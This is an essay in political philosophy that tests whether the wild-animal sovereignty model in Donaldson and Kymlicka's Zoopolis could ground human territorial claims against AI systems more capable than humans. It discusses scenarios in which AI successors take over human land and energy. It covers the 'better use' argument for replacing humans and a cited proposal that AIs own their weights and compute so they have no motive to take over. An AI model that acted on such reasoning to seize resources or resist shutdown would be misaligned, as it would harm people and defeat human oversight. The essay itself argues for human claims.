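# Wild animal sovereignty as a model for human territorial claims against more capable AI

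## The sovereignty model and the claim it is asked to support

Wild animal sovereignty is the view in political philosophy that wild animal communities have a right to govern themselves on their own territory, free from conquest, settlement and outside rule. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka set it out in *Zoopolis* (2011), which treats animal rights as a matter of politics as well as ethics. On this view, which this report calls the sovereignty model, humans must leave the animals' land alone, even though humans are far more capable and could find many uses for it.

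AI systems may come to surpass humans as humans surpass other animals, and they would have uses for the land, energy and materials that humans use. If superior ability gives humans no title to the boreal forest, perhaps it would also give such systems no title to the places where humans live.

### Basic rights and group rights

Most animal rights theory before *Zoopolis* dealt with what humans owe every animal simply because it can feel. Donaldson and Kymlicka keep the view that every sentient being, meaning one whose experiences matter to it, has universal basic rights, whatever group it belongs to. In *Political Animals?*, a review of the book, Grandjean (2014) writes that these rights rule out torture, experimentation, ownership, enslavement, imprisonment and killing. Nobody may violate them for someone else's gain, so it would be wrong to kill a baboon for its organs even to save five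 humans.

Basic rights do not protect animals from losing their habitat, though. If a company drains a marsh, the herons there will disappear even if no one harms them directly. Grandjean notes in summarizing the book that laws against cruelty have improved in Western countries, but that these gains are small compared with the habitat lost to a growing human population.

Donaldson and Kymlicka therefore add group rights, which depend on a group of animals' relationship to human society. They model these rights on relations among humans. A state owes everyone on Earth respect for their human rights. It also owes its own citizens votes and pensions, resident foreigners something less, and other nations respect for their borders. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, a reply to two critics, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) insist that the duties across borders are also duties of justice,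 not charity, and that law and politics should enforce them.

*Political Animals*, Donaldson and Kymlicka's essay on their later book *Animals and the Right to Politics*, groups animals by whether they share a society with humans and whether they share a place with them.

Humans bred domesticated animals, such as dogs, cows and chickens, into human society and closed off most other ways for them to live. They are therefore owed co-citizenship as a matter of justice, including a claim to public health care and protection from predators.

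Liminal animals, such as crows, rats, raccoons and urban coyotes, live among humans without cooperating with them. Donaldson and Kymlicka call them denizens, residents with a secure right to stay who are not full members of the society around them. Humans may not exterminate them as pests, but need not protect a backyard sparrow from hawks, because that would mean caging it.

Wild animals share neither. They keep away from humans, resist captivity and often depend on one particular habitat. They are the sovereign ones.

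The boundaries in this scheme are sometimes unclear. Grandjean asks whether ants are wild or liminal, and points out that a moose can fall into a swimming pool. This is a modest problem for animals, since most cases are clear, but a larger one for humans facing AI, because it is not obvious which of the three positions humans would occupy.

### What sovereignty protects

Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that rights protect important interests against standard threats. Sovereignty protects a community's interest in keeping up a way of life that depends on a particular territory, and the threats are conquest, colonization, displacement and alien rule. In an interview, GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka says that outsiders may not expel a people, take its land and resources, turn it into a client state or push unfair burdens such as pollution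 across its border. Sovereignty also gives a community a secure position from which to negotiate over trade, passage and help.

Donaldson and Kymlicka demand a lot of humans. They want no further building, road construction or resource extraction in wild territory, an end to pollution that reaches it, and no human population growth beyond what already developed areas can sustain.

Sovereignty differs from ownership. An owner holds land under a legal system that defines ownership, taxes the land and can sometimes take it, while a sovereign community runs that system. A community can therefore keep all its land but lose its sovereignty by becoming a client state, and a foreigner who buys a farm does not gain sovereignty over it. Sovereignty is also looser than ownership in one respect. As Grandjean reads the book, it does not require exclusive control of a territory, only enough secure access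 for the community to thrive, so several sovereign communities may share the same territory.

The difference between property and sovereignty matters once AI systems can own things. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving them inalienable legal ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power they run on, on the grounds that an AI's main motive for taking over would be the human power to switch it off. This is a property claim within a legal order. Humans could grant it and remain sovereign, much as a country can let a foreign firm own a factory, although an inalienable right to computing power would limit the country's control over some of its own electricity. The reverse case is more worrying, because humans who held only property rights could lose their land to far richer AI buyers through a long series of honest sales. Both points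 are inferences from the distinction, and no cited author draws them.

Having one's interests counted is an even weaker protection. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, one of the two critics, would have humans take account of wild animals' interests when deciding where to settle and build, so that those interests "count morally for something". Donaldson and Kymlicka think this would be hopeless as a safeguard, because humans do the weighing and want enormous amounts of land. They point to the European colonization of the Americas, where a theory that gave weight to everyone's interests let the larger and stronger group prevail. They argue that wild animals need a right to possess a particular place, which outsiders must respect even when they want the land.

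Rights also have a "fallback function", discussed in *Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014), that comes into play when sympathy and affection have faded or were never there. This is much of their appeal for humans facing more capable AI, because a system could weigh human interests fairly against its own, or against those of a billion copies of itself, and conclude that the human interests added up to less.

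### The human question

An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that is more capable than humans and able to take over the resources humans rely on. If such successors could use the Earth's land, energy and materials, would humans have a claim to some of these resources that it would be wrong for them to override, even if the successors stood to gain? And would that claim still hold when humans are less capable?

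The sovereignty model looks most promising in how it handles unequal capability. Much liberal thinking about justice starts from parties of roughly equal strength. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, quote the philosopher John Rawls, who included among the normal conditions of justice that no one party can dominate the rest. They doubt that this would hold between humans and AI systems that can copy themselves easily and last indefinitely. Wild animals never met that condition with respect to humans. Their claim rests on their need for a place and the danger of losing it, and they need the right because humans have the power to take the land.

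Inequality may still limit what the right provides. A respondent in *Political Animals*, the GLOBALCIT online debate that included Donaldson and Kymlicka's essay, expects relations between humans and wild animals to remain so unequal that the equality of states cannot extend to the animals. Humans would protect the animals' habitats without treating them as equal participants in global governance. By the same logic, AI successors might protect land for humans but give them no say in anything beyond it.

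A territorial claim can bind only an agent that can have duties. Marx and Tiefensee (2015), in *Of Animals, Robots and Men*, argue that this requires being able to weigh reasons and act on them. Humans can do this, which is why animals can have claims against them. Whether AI successors could is an open question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that present systems lack the two capacities that would make them persons, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, though they think developers may soon be able to build systems with both. If a successor could not have duties, it could not wrong a town by taking its river, and the town's claim would hold only against the people who built and released the successor.

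In a related objection to the animal case, Grandjean argues that international justice makes sense only between parties that can answer for what they do, and that animals cannot. Humans can, since they make treaties and keep at least some of them. In the human case, the objection therefore concerns whether the more capable AI can answer for what it does.

Events in 2026 have made this less remote. On November 3, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, the buildings that house AI's computing hardware, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town voted in favor of data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz 2026) reports that voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control. These contests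 were between residents and companies, and no AI system made a claim, but a successor would want the same land and electricity. The standing of AI systems is also in dispute. Since 2022, a dozen US states have considered bills to deny them legal personhood, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who argue that an AI system could be a person without feeling anything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which a superintelligence covers the planet's surface with data centers and power plants.

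Any human territorial claim faces the better-use argument, which holds that land may pass from its occupants to others who would make more of it. European colonists could find this idea in John Locke. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes and rejects an AI version, in which humans have run the world badly and would be selfish to stand in the way of a better intelligence. Some of the public arguments collected in *Why They Disagree* (2025) go further and present AI as a way to carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans die out.

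### Who has made the argument so far

Donaldson and Kymlicka developed their sovereignty model for wild animals, and no published work known as of December 2026 applies it to humans facing AI, though several come close.

Marx and Tiefensee apply the idea of membership from *Zoopolis* to robots and ask whether robots might become co-citizens of humans. They remark that if robots soon outstrip humans and have no need to cooperate, citizenship might be the least of anyone's worries, but they don't pursue the point. Risse (2023), in *Moral Status and Political Membership*, considers what moral status superintelligences might acknowledge in humans and proposes a political order that both would share. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, uses animal ethics as one precedent for how a superintelligence might regard humanity,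 and rates as likely the principle that such a being would put its own needs above human ones. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses human treatment of animals as a yardstick for how well an AI handles weaker beings. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, has headings for justice, democracy and rights, but none for territory.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar come closest to this argument in *Artificial Persons* when they ask, but leave open, whether humans and artificial persons would live under one constitution or relate as two groups under something like Rawls's law of peoples, his account of justice between societies. In the GBS Schweiz interview, Kymlicka also uses "law of peoples" for what should govern relations between humans and wild animals. But *Artificial Persons* mentions *Zoopolis* only in a footnote about the standing of animals. Connecting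 the two works is an inference, as is nearly everything below about the human case.

Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that humans undermine the moral foundation of their own claim to self-government when they destroy animals' capacity to govern themselves. Anyone who wants to apply the sovereignty model to humans therefore has to accept it for animals first, along with its limits on human expansion.

### The seven steps

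Making out the human claim takes seven steps, and failure means something different at each.

1. **Deciding whether humans and AI systems share a society.** Sovereignty suits groups that live apart. If humans and AI turn out to be members of one society, humans would have the rights of citizens or denizens in it and would need a different argument for land.
2. **Choosing the ground of the claim.** There has to be a reason why humans are entitled to particular places, and one that does not depend on being human. Without it the claim is a preference for one's own kind.
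3. **Naming who holds the claim.** Candidates include humanity as a whole, existing states and smaller peoples. If none will do, there is nobody for AI successors to negotiate with, and nobody whose consent could count.
4. **Testing whether the holder is fit to govern itself.** A failed state is a political community so unable to protect its members that outsiders may be justified in stepping in. If humanity is one, humans might keep their homes and basic rights and lose the right to run their own affairs.
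5. **Drawing the boundary and what may cross it.** A claim with no boundary could be perfectly sound and still tell an AI successor nothing about where to stop.
6. **Weighing the claim against a better use of the land.** If the better-use argument wins, humans hold their territory only until someone more capable wants it.
7. **Finding who will enforce the claim.** Failure here would not make the claim false. AI successors that took the land would still be doing wrong, and humans would have no means of stopping them.

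## Deciding whether humans and AI systems share a society

Donaldson and Kymlicka give sovereignty only to animals that live apart from humans. A wolf pack has a claim to keep people out of its valley. A sheepdog lives among people, so its claim is to a fair share in the life of the farm and the town. If humans and AI systems belong to one society, humans likewise have a claim to a fair share in that society, not to a territory of their own.

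### The two axes

In their newer work, Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish two dimensions, social entanglement (sharing a society) and geographic entanglement (sharing a place). Animals are socially entangled with humans if they take part in a common scheme of cooperation, with shared norms and some trust. Each combination of social and geographic entanglement calls for a different political relation.

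| Shared society? | Shared place? | Animals | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Domesticated, such as dogs and cows | Co-citizenship |
| No | Yes | Liminal, such as crows and rats | Co-denizenship |
| No | No | Wild, such as animals of the high Arctic | Diplomacy |
| Yes | No | None | None |

Donaldson and Kymlicka do not discuss the last row, presumably because no animal can cooperate with people it never comes near.

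Co-citizens share power over one society. Donaldson and Kymlicka picture this happening in small, face-to-face settings, which they call the agora after the Greek public square. Co-denizens run their own affairs and coordinate only their use of shared land, through what Donaldson and Kymlicka call a place-based polity. Diplomacy, or "treaty federalism", is for communities that govern themselves on their own land and agree on terms where their interests overlap.

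Living apart does not require complete isolation. Global warming affects the Arctic, and state borders cross it. Donaldson and Kymlicka still count the animals there as wild because they have very little contact with humans in their daily lives and do not see themselves as part of a shared community.

### Where AI systems fall today

On the social axis, today's AI systems look like insiders. Companies train them on human writing and correct them until people find them useful and tolerable, and more than a billion people use them. Animal domestication was a similar process that took far longer. Donaldson and Kymlicka write that it worked only with animals that could learn from humans and trust them, and that it often strengthened those abilities. In *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), Risse cites Müller's proposal to use animal domestication as the model for bringing AI into human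 life.

Whether humans and AI systems share a place is harder to decide. Data centers stand on land that some state governs, and they draw on the same grid as nearby homes. But a single AI system can run in many buildings at once, and a nurse in Lagos might work all day with a system whose hardware is in Iowa. That is a shared society without a shared place, the empty row of the table. A population of AI systems could maintain such a society with humans from a desert or from orbit, and no animal case offers guidance on what the two groups would then owe each other.

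Marx and Tiefensee use a stricter test of membership, which requires both living in the same space and depending on one another. They assume that robots will at least start out living among humans, so the open question for them is dependence. To test for it, they imagine a world without public cooperation, where everyone fights alone. A person would be badly off there, but their dog would not be as long as they kept feeding it. Marx and Tiefensee conclude that dogs have no stake of their own in public life and belong to families rather than political communities. Children do have a stake, because they would suffer if public cooperation ended.

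An AI system meets this test better than a dog does. Without public cooperation there would be no power grid, no chip factories and nobody to replace failed servers, and the system would soon stop running. Marx and Tiefensee therefore think that robots might have to count as full members, and so as co-citizens, if they can reach their goals only by joining the human cooperative venture. This assumes that the robots have interests, since robots without interests are tools. Whether they have interests is a question about their moral status.

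For now, either humans and AI systems share a society, or humans share one with each other and use AI in it. Either way, AI systems are not a foreign people against whom humans could assert sovereignty. Some researchers hope to keep it that way. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose that humans and superintelligent AI shape a common set of values together. Humans would keep the final decision in overseeing the AI, but would also have to let their own values change.

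A few human communities are exceptions. *Political Theory of the Digital Age* opens its account of technology and politics with the Amish, who take great care to control how technology shapes their future. People who reject AI, or whom it has never reached, are closest to the wild animals' position and could make the sovereignty claim today.

### Separate peoples

If AI systems became independent, humans and AI might form two peoples, and humans would have everything the sovereignty model offers.

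Separation between humans and AI systems seems easier to reach than the animal case suggests. For animals, Donaldson and Kymlicka look for minimal contact, but human nations meet a looser standard. Canada and the United States trade constantly and share a language, yet they remain separate nations, each with its own courts, taxes and elections. Since Donaldson and Kymlicka borrowed sovereignty from relations among human nations, the looser standard seems right for humans and AI. An AI population could sell medicines to humans every day and still be a separate people, provided that neither side governed the other.

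The drawback of sovereignty is that a people cannot claim a share of its neighbor's wealth as members of the same society. Donaldson and Kymlicka deny wild animals a place in public health insurance because, they argue, including them would mean trapping them and regulating their food and movement. They allow rescue from plagues and natural disasters when it does not undermine the animals' sovereignty. Humans could enroll in an AI-run health scheme without being caged, so the practical obstacle is smaller. But such a scheme depends on its members following norms that keep risks down, so humans who joined would be accepting rules about how to live from the AI systems that ran it.

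The closest published description of this outcome is Libertarian Utopia, one of the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios that Risse summarizes. In it, the world has machine-only, human-only and mixed zones, and a robust system of property rights maintains this arrangement. Property is a weak foundation for it, since the owners in a human-only zone could sell the zone plot by plot.

### Co-citizens of one society

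Humans might gain more from co-citizenship with AI than from territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka want health care, education, emergency services, labor law and public spaces to serve domesticated animals as well as people, in a society that belongs to both. On the same terms, humans could claim a share of everything AI produced. But they would lose the right to keep AI out of any region, since citizens can usually live where they like in their own country.

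Humans would also need a real say in decisions. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that politics with animals has to happen at a scale and pace that suit the animals, who work things out through direct experience. They describe sanctuaries for rescued farm animals where people watch how the animals use the land and respond to what look like proposals, for instance by digging a larger pond or adding heat shelters. The equivalent for AI citizens would be to wait for a town meeting on a matter they could settle in seconds.

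AI systems might prefer the sanctuary method of watching what humans do and inferring what they want without asking. Humans would have good reason to object. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that it is wrong to treat individuals as dependent in areas where they can act for themselves.

Marx and Tiefensee's account of citizenship poses a further danger. They hold that young children and people with mental disabilities are citizens but not full citizens. Politics must take their interests into account, but they do not vote, because they cannot understand political decisions well enough to make them. If AI citizens applied this rule by their own standards of understanding, they could put every human adult in the same class. Humans could then claim only that their interests be counted, which Donaldson and Kymlicka think is a poor safeguard for animals.

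Donaldson and Kymlicka's own view protects humans better, because they don't make citizenship depend on reasoning ability and they accept forms of agency that rely on other people's help. Marx and Tiefensee object that this can make agency very thin. *Zoopolis* counts dogs as agents of political change partly because their presence in public places prompts people to rethink the rules, but they note that polluted air prompts policy changes too. If humans influenced an AI-run government only this way, calling them citizens would not mean much. The later emphasis on sharing power in the agora answers part of this objection, though it relies on the stronger side's willingness to slow down.

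### Denizens on land that AI runs

Humans might also go on living where they live now while AI systems ran the country around them. These humans would be what Donaldson and Kymlicka call denizens, who have a right to stay and to be free from interference, and duties to coordinate with others and not to exhaust the resources they share.

They illustrate this with their home city of Kingston, Canada, which has beavers, swans, crows and coyotes. If the city respected these animals as denizens, it could not build a highway or block a waterway if doing so endangered them or cut them off from resources. It could lock its food away and use hazing, such as loud noise, to keep coyotes at a distance. It would have no duty to help raise young coyotes or to find them satisfying work.

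Applied to humans, the wild animal sovereignty model would require AI successors to route their power lines and cooling water so that human towns kept their supplies. The AI successors could scare people away from a substation, and they would not owe people schools or pensions.

Keshen, reviewing *Zoopolis*, compares the legal protection of such in-between animals with that of migrant workers, tourists and the Amish. Humans living as denizens across the whole Earth would be more exposed than tourists, because they would have no other country to go to if they were treated badly. The Amish are a closer comparison for humans, because they have a permanent home and choose to stay out of much of the life around them.

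Donaldson and Kymlicka also count animals as liminal if they survive in small pockets after human building has cut them off from wilder land. A town surrounded by data centers and solar fields would be in that position. Its people would have a right to stay, but their way of life could change a great deal, just as many liminal animals have become nocturnal to avoid humans.

### Who brought whom into society

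Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that humans owe domesticated animals citizenship because humans brought them into society and closed off the alternatives. With more capable AI, the less capable party, humans, built the other and brought it into society. If the argument carries over unchanged, humans owe AI systems citizenship. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reach a related conclusion in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* about possible AIs that differ from humans in no morally relevant respect. They argue that the makers of such AIs would probably owe them more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children.

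AI successors could not bring people into a society that people had founded, but they could leave people no other way to live. Suppose that AI systems ran the farms, the power grid and the hospitals, and that after two generations no town could feed itself without them. People would then be much like domesticated animals, which Donaldson and Kymlicka say have lost the traditions that would let them survive on their own. If the successors had caused this dependence, they would owe people membership.

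People who willingly handed their farms over to AI systems might have a weaker claim to citizenship based on dependence than cows, which never agreed to become dependent. The more freely people gave up their independence, the weaker this claim would be. But their grandchildren would live with the result without having agreed to it.

Who created whom matters much less to the claim to territory, which rests on living in a place and needing it. People lived in their towns before any AI system existed, and they still need those towns.

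An AI system's origin affects its claim to live among humans. European settlers in the Americas came from somewhere else, but an AI system built in Ohio did not choose to be there and has no other home to return to. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that every human born or adopted into a community has the rights of a member. If an AI system had interests of its own, the same principle would give it some claim to live where humans had made it. Humans could object if it took more than its share, but they could not call its mere presence an invasion. The sovereignty model includes no such claim for human settlers in wild territory, because they are outsiders.

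Creating AI would not give humans a right to rule it either. Risse compares machines with children. Roman law allowed a father to own his children, but Risse argues that the children's humanity overrides any claim based on having produced them. A machine with the right kind of moral status could not be owned for the same reason. Humans who claimed that AI owed them land because they had created it would be relying on the same kind of claim as the Roman father.

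Creating AI systems gives humans influence over them, at least for a time. Zeng and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. They add that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behavior, whereas humans still have a chance to shape the behavior of superintelligent machines.

### What status a superintelligence might grant

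Humans could be treaty partners, citizens or denizens only if their AI successors saw them as beings who can be wronged. According to Risse, if AI enters human life slowly and fairly harmoniously, humans will decide what status to give machines. If it enters fast, through an intelligence explosion in which machines design ever smarter machines, the machines may decide instead. Risse thinks philosophers are badly unprepared for the fast case.

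Risse describes a moral community as one whose members take each other's moral status seriously, rather than one where the strong treat the weak mostly as means, as humans treat animals. He asks what reasons a superintelligence would have to belong to such a community with humans, and finds a different answer in each of four theories.

David Hume held that reason does not determine anyone's goals, so a superintelligence could understand humans perfectly and still care only about making paper clips. Immanuel Kant thought that reason does determine some goals. Roughly, he argued that anyone who values anything must value the capacity to value, and since other rational beings share that capacity, an agent who destroys it in them contradicts itself. A Kantian superintelligence would treat humans better than humans treat each other, because it would follow reason more consistently. Risse doubts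 that the contradiction is real. I can value my own capacity to value without valuing yours, so disregarding yours may be unreasonable without being contradictory.

Thomas Hobbes argued that people who fear attack from each other accept a common authority to be safe. Several rival superintelligences might do the same among themselves. Risse notes that this would not happen if there were only one superintelligence, or if all were linked, and that it is unclear whether such an authority would benefit humans.

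There is reason to doubt that more capable AI systems would respect a human territorial claim. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), Brian Barry takes up Hume's account of the conditions in which justice arises, which include a rough equality of power. Barry reads it as an explanation of when moral constraints actually work. On that reading, it explains why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia, and how humans have treated other animals. The account describes what people have done and not what they ought to do, so it does not refute the human claim. But it is a strong reason not to rely on fear or mutual advantage to get the claim respected.

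T. M. Scanlon's view helps humans most. Risse takes from it the idea that morality consists in responding appropriately to what something is. A superintelligence might find that the human brain deserves respect and protection. Risse admits that animal brains are also remarkable and that humans have not treated animals accordingly, but thinks a superintelligence might do better. The view also supports a territorial claim, although Risse does not make this argument. If humans by nature live in particular places and depend on them, then taking those places away would be a poor response to what humans are.

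Risse also asks what kind of politics humans and superintelligences might share, and finds no shared political life in any of Tegmark's scenarios. His own proposal borrows Rawls's idea of public reason, in which people with very different worldviews settle on terms they can all accept. Superintelligences might find such an arrangement worth joining, partly because their knowledge would all have grown out of human knowledge. Risse calls this speculative. The arrangement would be a form of co-citizenship that gives humans a voice in a common government without reserving any territory for them.

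### How one relation could become another

The present arrangement depends on AI systems needing people, and they may come to need people less. Marx and Tiefensee expect that robots as intelligent as humans would soon become far more intelligent, and might then have no reason to cooperate.

Human owners of AI could start the same process earlier, before any machine had interests of its own. Risse (2019), in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, points out that landowners once needed tenants and that factory owners needed workers and customers. If wealth came to depend mainly on data and algorithms, its owners might need very few other people. They could withdraw to gated communities where machines grew the food. Everyone else might then find their claims as members of society ignored. They would still legally be citizens, but they would live more like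 denizens.

On Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, membership does not lapse when someone stops being useful. They say that domesticated animals have a right to full membership in societies built on their "blood and sweat", so a retired plow horse is as much a member as a working one. Humans could make a similar claim to AI successors, since people wrote the text that trained them and built the factories and power stations that keep them running. An account that ties membership to present cooperation offers humans less protection. Marx and Tiefensee require members to depend on one another, and that condition would fail once AI systems no longer depended on humans.

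AI systems might also leave human society. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that domesticated animals may leave where they can do so safely, but think few can at present, partly because little unsettled land remains and wild animals have rights to it. If that reasoning applied to AI, an AI population would also have a right to leave, but not to take others' land. Almost all habitable land on Earth is home to humans or wild animals, so the AI population would have to go somewhere that harmed neither, or accept land that humans agreed to give up. Humans and the AI population would then be two peoples, and humans could make the sovereignty claim in full.

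Dependence on AI could undermine a human claim to sovereignty. Donaldson and Kymlicka object both to needless paternalism and to inducing dependence in others, as humans have done by breeding animals. A human nation that had forgotten how to run its own water system would find it hard to live as a separate people, even with a secure border. It could still ask for co-citizenship, but the AI systems it asked would control its water. For humans who want to keep the sovereignty claim available, retaining the skills to live without AI matters as much as any argument about rights.

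### Beings who are no longer human

All of this assumes that humans and AI systems can be told apart. Risse expects the line between them to blur as people add artificial parts to their bodies and machines include organic ones. He also considers the possibility of people uploading their brains to computers.

Donaldson and Kymlicka touch on this question in a passage about animals that kill each other for food. They argue that theories of justice must work with beings as they are. Humans, for instance, are embodied and mortal, and most people think it would be wrong to devote endless resources to abolishing death. Donaldson and Kymlicka mention speculation that people might live much longer, or forever by moving their consciousness to a computer, and say that if humans became "post-human", "a new theory of justice" would be needed.

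The remark is about changed humans, but it applies at least as well to AI successors. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the natures of digital minds may differ so much from human nature that present norms would not always suit them. Donaldson and Kymlicka's case for sovereignty assumes beings that live in one place at a time and suffer when they lose that place. AI systems that could move to another continent overnight might have little need for that protection, and a theory of what humans owed them would have to start from their actual needs.

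That leaves the human half of the argument largely intact, because people who still live in bodies, in particular places, fit the sovereignty model however much the other side has changed. People who uploaded themselves would be a harder case. They might still feel attached to the valley where they grew up, but they would no longer depend on its river for water, so their claim to the valley would be weaker than that of neighbors who had kept their bodies.

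## Choosing the ground of the claim

The ground of a territorial claim is the feature of a community that obliges outsiders to leave its land alone. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed five grounds for giving wild animals territory. One, which also decided the case of the valley, is the animals' need to live in their own way in a particular place. The others are their control of territory, their ownership of it, their political life and their care for the land. For animals, the choice makes little practical difference, since any of the five would protect their land from development.

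The choice of ground matters more for humans than for wild animals. Someone who argues for chimpanzees can appeal to standards that other humans already accept. Humans arguing with AI successors could not count on shared standards, because the successors might be better at everything and set their standards to match their own abilities. So a ground is useful to humans only if it holds against a more capable outsider, even one that sets higher standards.

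### A way of life that needs a place

The original argument for wild animal sovereignty, in chapter 6 of *Zoopolis*, grounds it in a community's interest in autonomy, whatever legal institutions the community has. A community has this interest if its members' flourishing depends on maintaining "their modes of social organization and self-regulation on their territory" (quoted in Papadopoulos 2022, *Indigenizing wild animal sovereignty*).

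The animals' well-being depends on running their lives in their own way, which in turn depends on having a certain place. Papadopoulos explains this dependence on place by pointing out that wild animals nest, mate, forage and migrate in particular places, and that even species that live alone or in pairs come together to breed.

Neither link involves intelligence. The criterion describes a community and its place, not the abilities of outsiders. Beavers would need their pond just as much if the engineers who want to drain it became ten times cleverer. Similarly, the people of a fishing village depend on their harbor and on their own customs for sharing the catch, and the arrival of a more capable AI would not reduce that dependence.

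*Zoopolis* does bring in ability at one point. In passages that Edmundson quotes in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, Donaldson and Kymlicka require a sovereign community to be able to meet the challenges it faces and to give its members a setting in which they can flourish. This test doesn't rank communities by ability, so a herd that gets through the winter passes even though humans do so more comfortably. Donaldson and Kymlicka also extend sovereignty to wild animals that show little sign of competent agency, because humans are fallible when they manage animals and because animals need autonomy to flourish.

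The appeal to fallibility is weaker when the outsider is an AI successor. Papadopoulos describes stopping the car for a turtle on a road and returning her to the lake side, where she had started. Turtles in the area nest on higher ground across the road, so the turtle would have had to cross again. A successor might make far fewer mistakes of this kind about humans. It might understand a town's water supply, illnesses and quarrels better than the town council does.

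Humans would then have to rely on the other reason, that people need to run their own affairs even when someone else could run them better. Most people believe this about individuals, who may choose a worse job or spouse than a wise adviser would pick for them. Many have believed it about nations too. The newspaper that Kwame Nkrumah founded in Accra in 1948, when Ghana was still a British colony, carried the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquility."

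The interest could still fade if the people themselves changed. Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that after many generations of domestication, the descendants of wild animals might be happy in a well-run zoo, but that nobody may sacrifice the animals alive now to bring that about. By this reasoning, an AI successor would not be justified in forcing people into comfortable dependence so that their descendants would be content. The reasoning is weaker against a slow change that each generation accepts, because eventually there might be nobody left who minded.

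### Whether habitat would be enough

The political theorist Bernd Ladwig denies that animals have an interest in governing themselves, which the sovereignty model assumes. *Animal rights* (Ladwig 2015) makes an interest-based case against citizenship for domesticated animals, and *Against Wild Animal Sovereignty* (Ladwig 2015) makes one against sovereignty for wild animals. Ladwig argues that rights protect interests, and that only a being that can form its will through its own reflection has an interest in self-government. On this view animals cannot do so, and wild animals could have the habitat they need without ruling themselves. Ladwig therefore sees nothing wrong in principle with human rule over animals.

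Edmundson reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a legally protected nature park with the same borders as the animals' supposed sovereign territory. Edmundson thinks the animals in the park would lose only the title of sovereign. They might even gain, because stewards of a park have duties to help its animals that they would not have toward a foreign nation. Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, also finds sovereignty a poor fit for wild animals' interests.

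Donaldson and Kymlicka answered Ladwig in *Interspecies Politics* (2015), and they have defended animals' interest in self-rule in several places since *Zoopolis*. Part of their evidence comes from animals that have food and safety but no control. Kymlicka points out in the GBS Schweiz interview that zoo animals have guaranteed welfare, yet most are miserable, many suffer psychological illness, and they resist and try to escape. This shows that animals need more than provision. A critic could reply that what they need is space and company, which a large park would give them.

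Elephants are a better case. In *Doing Politics with Animals*, an interview about the 2025 book, Donaldson told Meijer that elephant communities fragment and break down when hunters kill the experienced elders. The survivors may still have all their habitat, but they have lost the teaching and leadership that held the group together. Ladwig could answer that the right not to be killed already forbids the hunting. Even so, the example shows that animals can lose something that habitat cannot replace.

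Donaldson and Kymlicka also object to leaving humans in charge. In *Scale Political* (2026), they reply to colleagues who, like Cochrane, think it is enough for humans to consider animals' interests. They argue that denying animals a political role of their own helps to keep them dominated. Bradshaw gives an example of the risk in *Animal Property Rights*. Developers had desert tortoises moved off land they wanted for a subdivision and into a conservation center, which they promised to fund. When the housing market crashed, they stopped paying, the center closed, and government biologists put down hundreds of the tortoises. A legally protected park would be safer, but a legislature could still abolish it.

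Ladwig's objection is much less of a problem for human claims. Adults form their will through reflection, so by Ladwig's standard they have an interest in self-rule. That interest is also easier to prove. Observers have to infer what a caged wolf wants from its pacing and escape attempts, whereas people can say what they want, and many have gone to prison for demanding self-government. Edmundson's question about the park also has a clear answer for humans. People in a well-run park the size of Portugal would lose their courts, their elections and the power to refuse the park's medicine.

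Resting the whole human claim on reflection would be a mistake, though. Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot reflect in Ladwig's sense, and an AI successor could set the standard higher than ordinary adults can meet, as it could with Marx and Tiefensee's test for voting. The *Zoopolis* criterion avoids both problems because it concerns a community's way of life and covers everyone who shares in it.

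### Control of territory

In *Simian Sovereignty* (1997), Robert Goodin, Carole Pateman and Roy Pateman proposed an internationally protected, autonomous territory for the great apes. They based the proposal on the rules that states already apply to one another. As Papadopoulos summarizes the argument, under the traditional system of states, called Westphalian after the peace of 1648, a community needs only to exercise authority over a distinct territory to be sovereign. Great apes live in such communities, so it is arbitrary to exclude them.

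The proposal built on the Declaration on Great Apes, published in Cavalieri and Singer's *The Great Ape Project* (1993). The declaration demanded the right to life, protection of liberty and freedom from torture for chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, with human guardians to defend their interests. Cavalieri and Singer argued that moral equality should rest on intelligence and a rich social and emotional life, which apes share with humans, rather than on being human.

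Papadopoulos objects that *Simian Sovereignty* makes the apes' claim depend on their similarity to humans, and so may exclude animals without a clear hierarchy or a permanent territory. Bradshaw similarly objects to protecting species for their humanlike intelligence, since this overlooks the sophisticated societies of ants and bees.

If apes qualify for sovereignty by resembling humans, who are now in charge, then humans would have to qualify by resembling their AI successors. Those successors might call a group self-governing only if it could coordinate a billion members without violence, and humans might fall further short of that standard than chimpanzees do of the human one.

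Cavalieri and Singer place the burden of proof on anyone who would exclude apes, and humans could try placing it on the successors. That would work only if the successors had some standard of their own that humans met. If the successors lived in territorial groups that respected one another's borders, humans could fairly ask why human borders counted for less, but this charge of inconsistency would fail if the successors had no borders.

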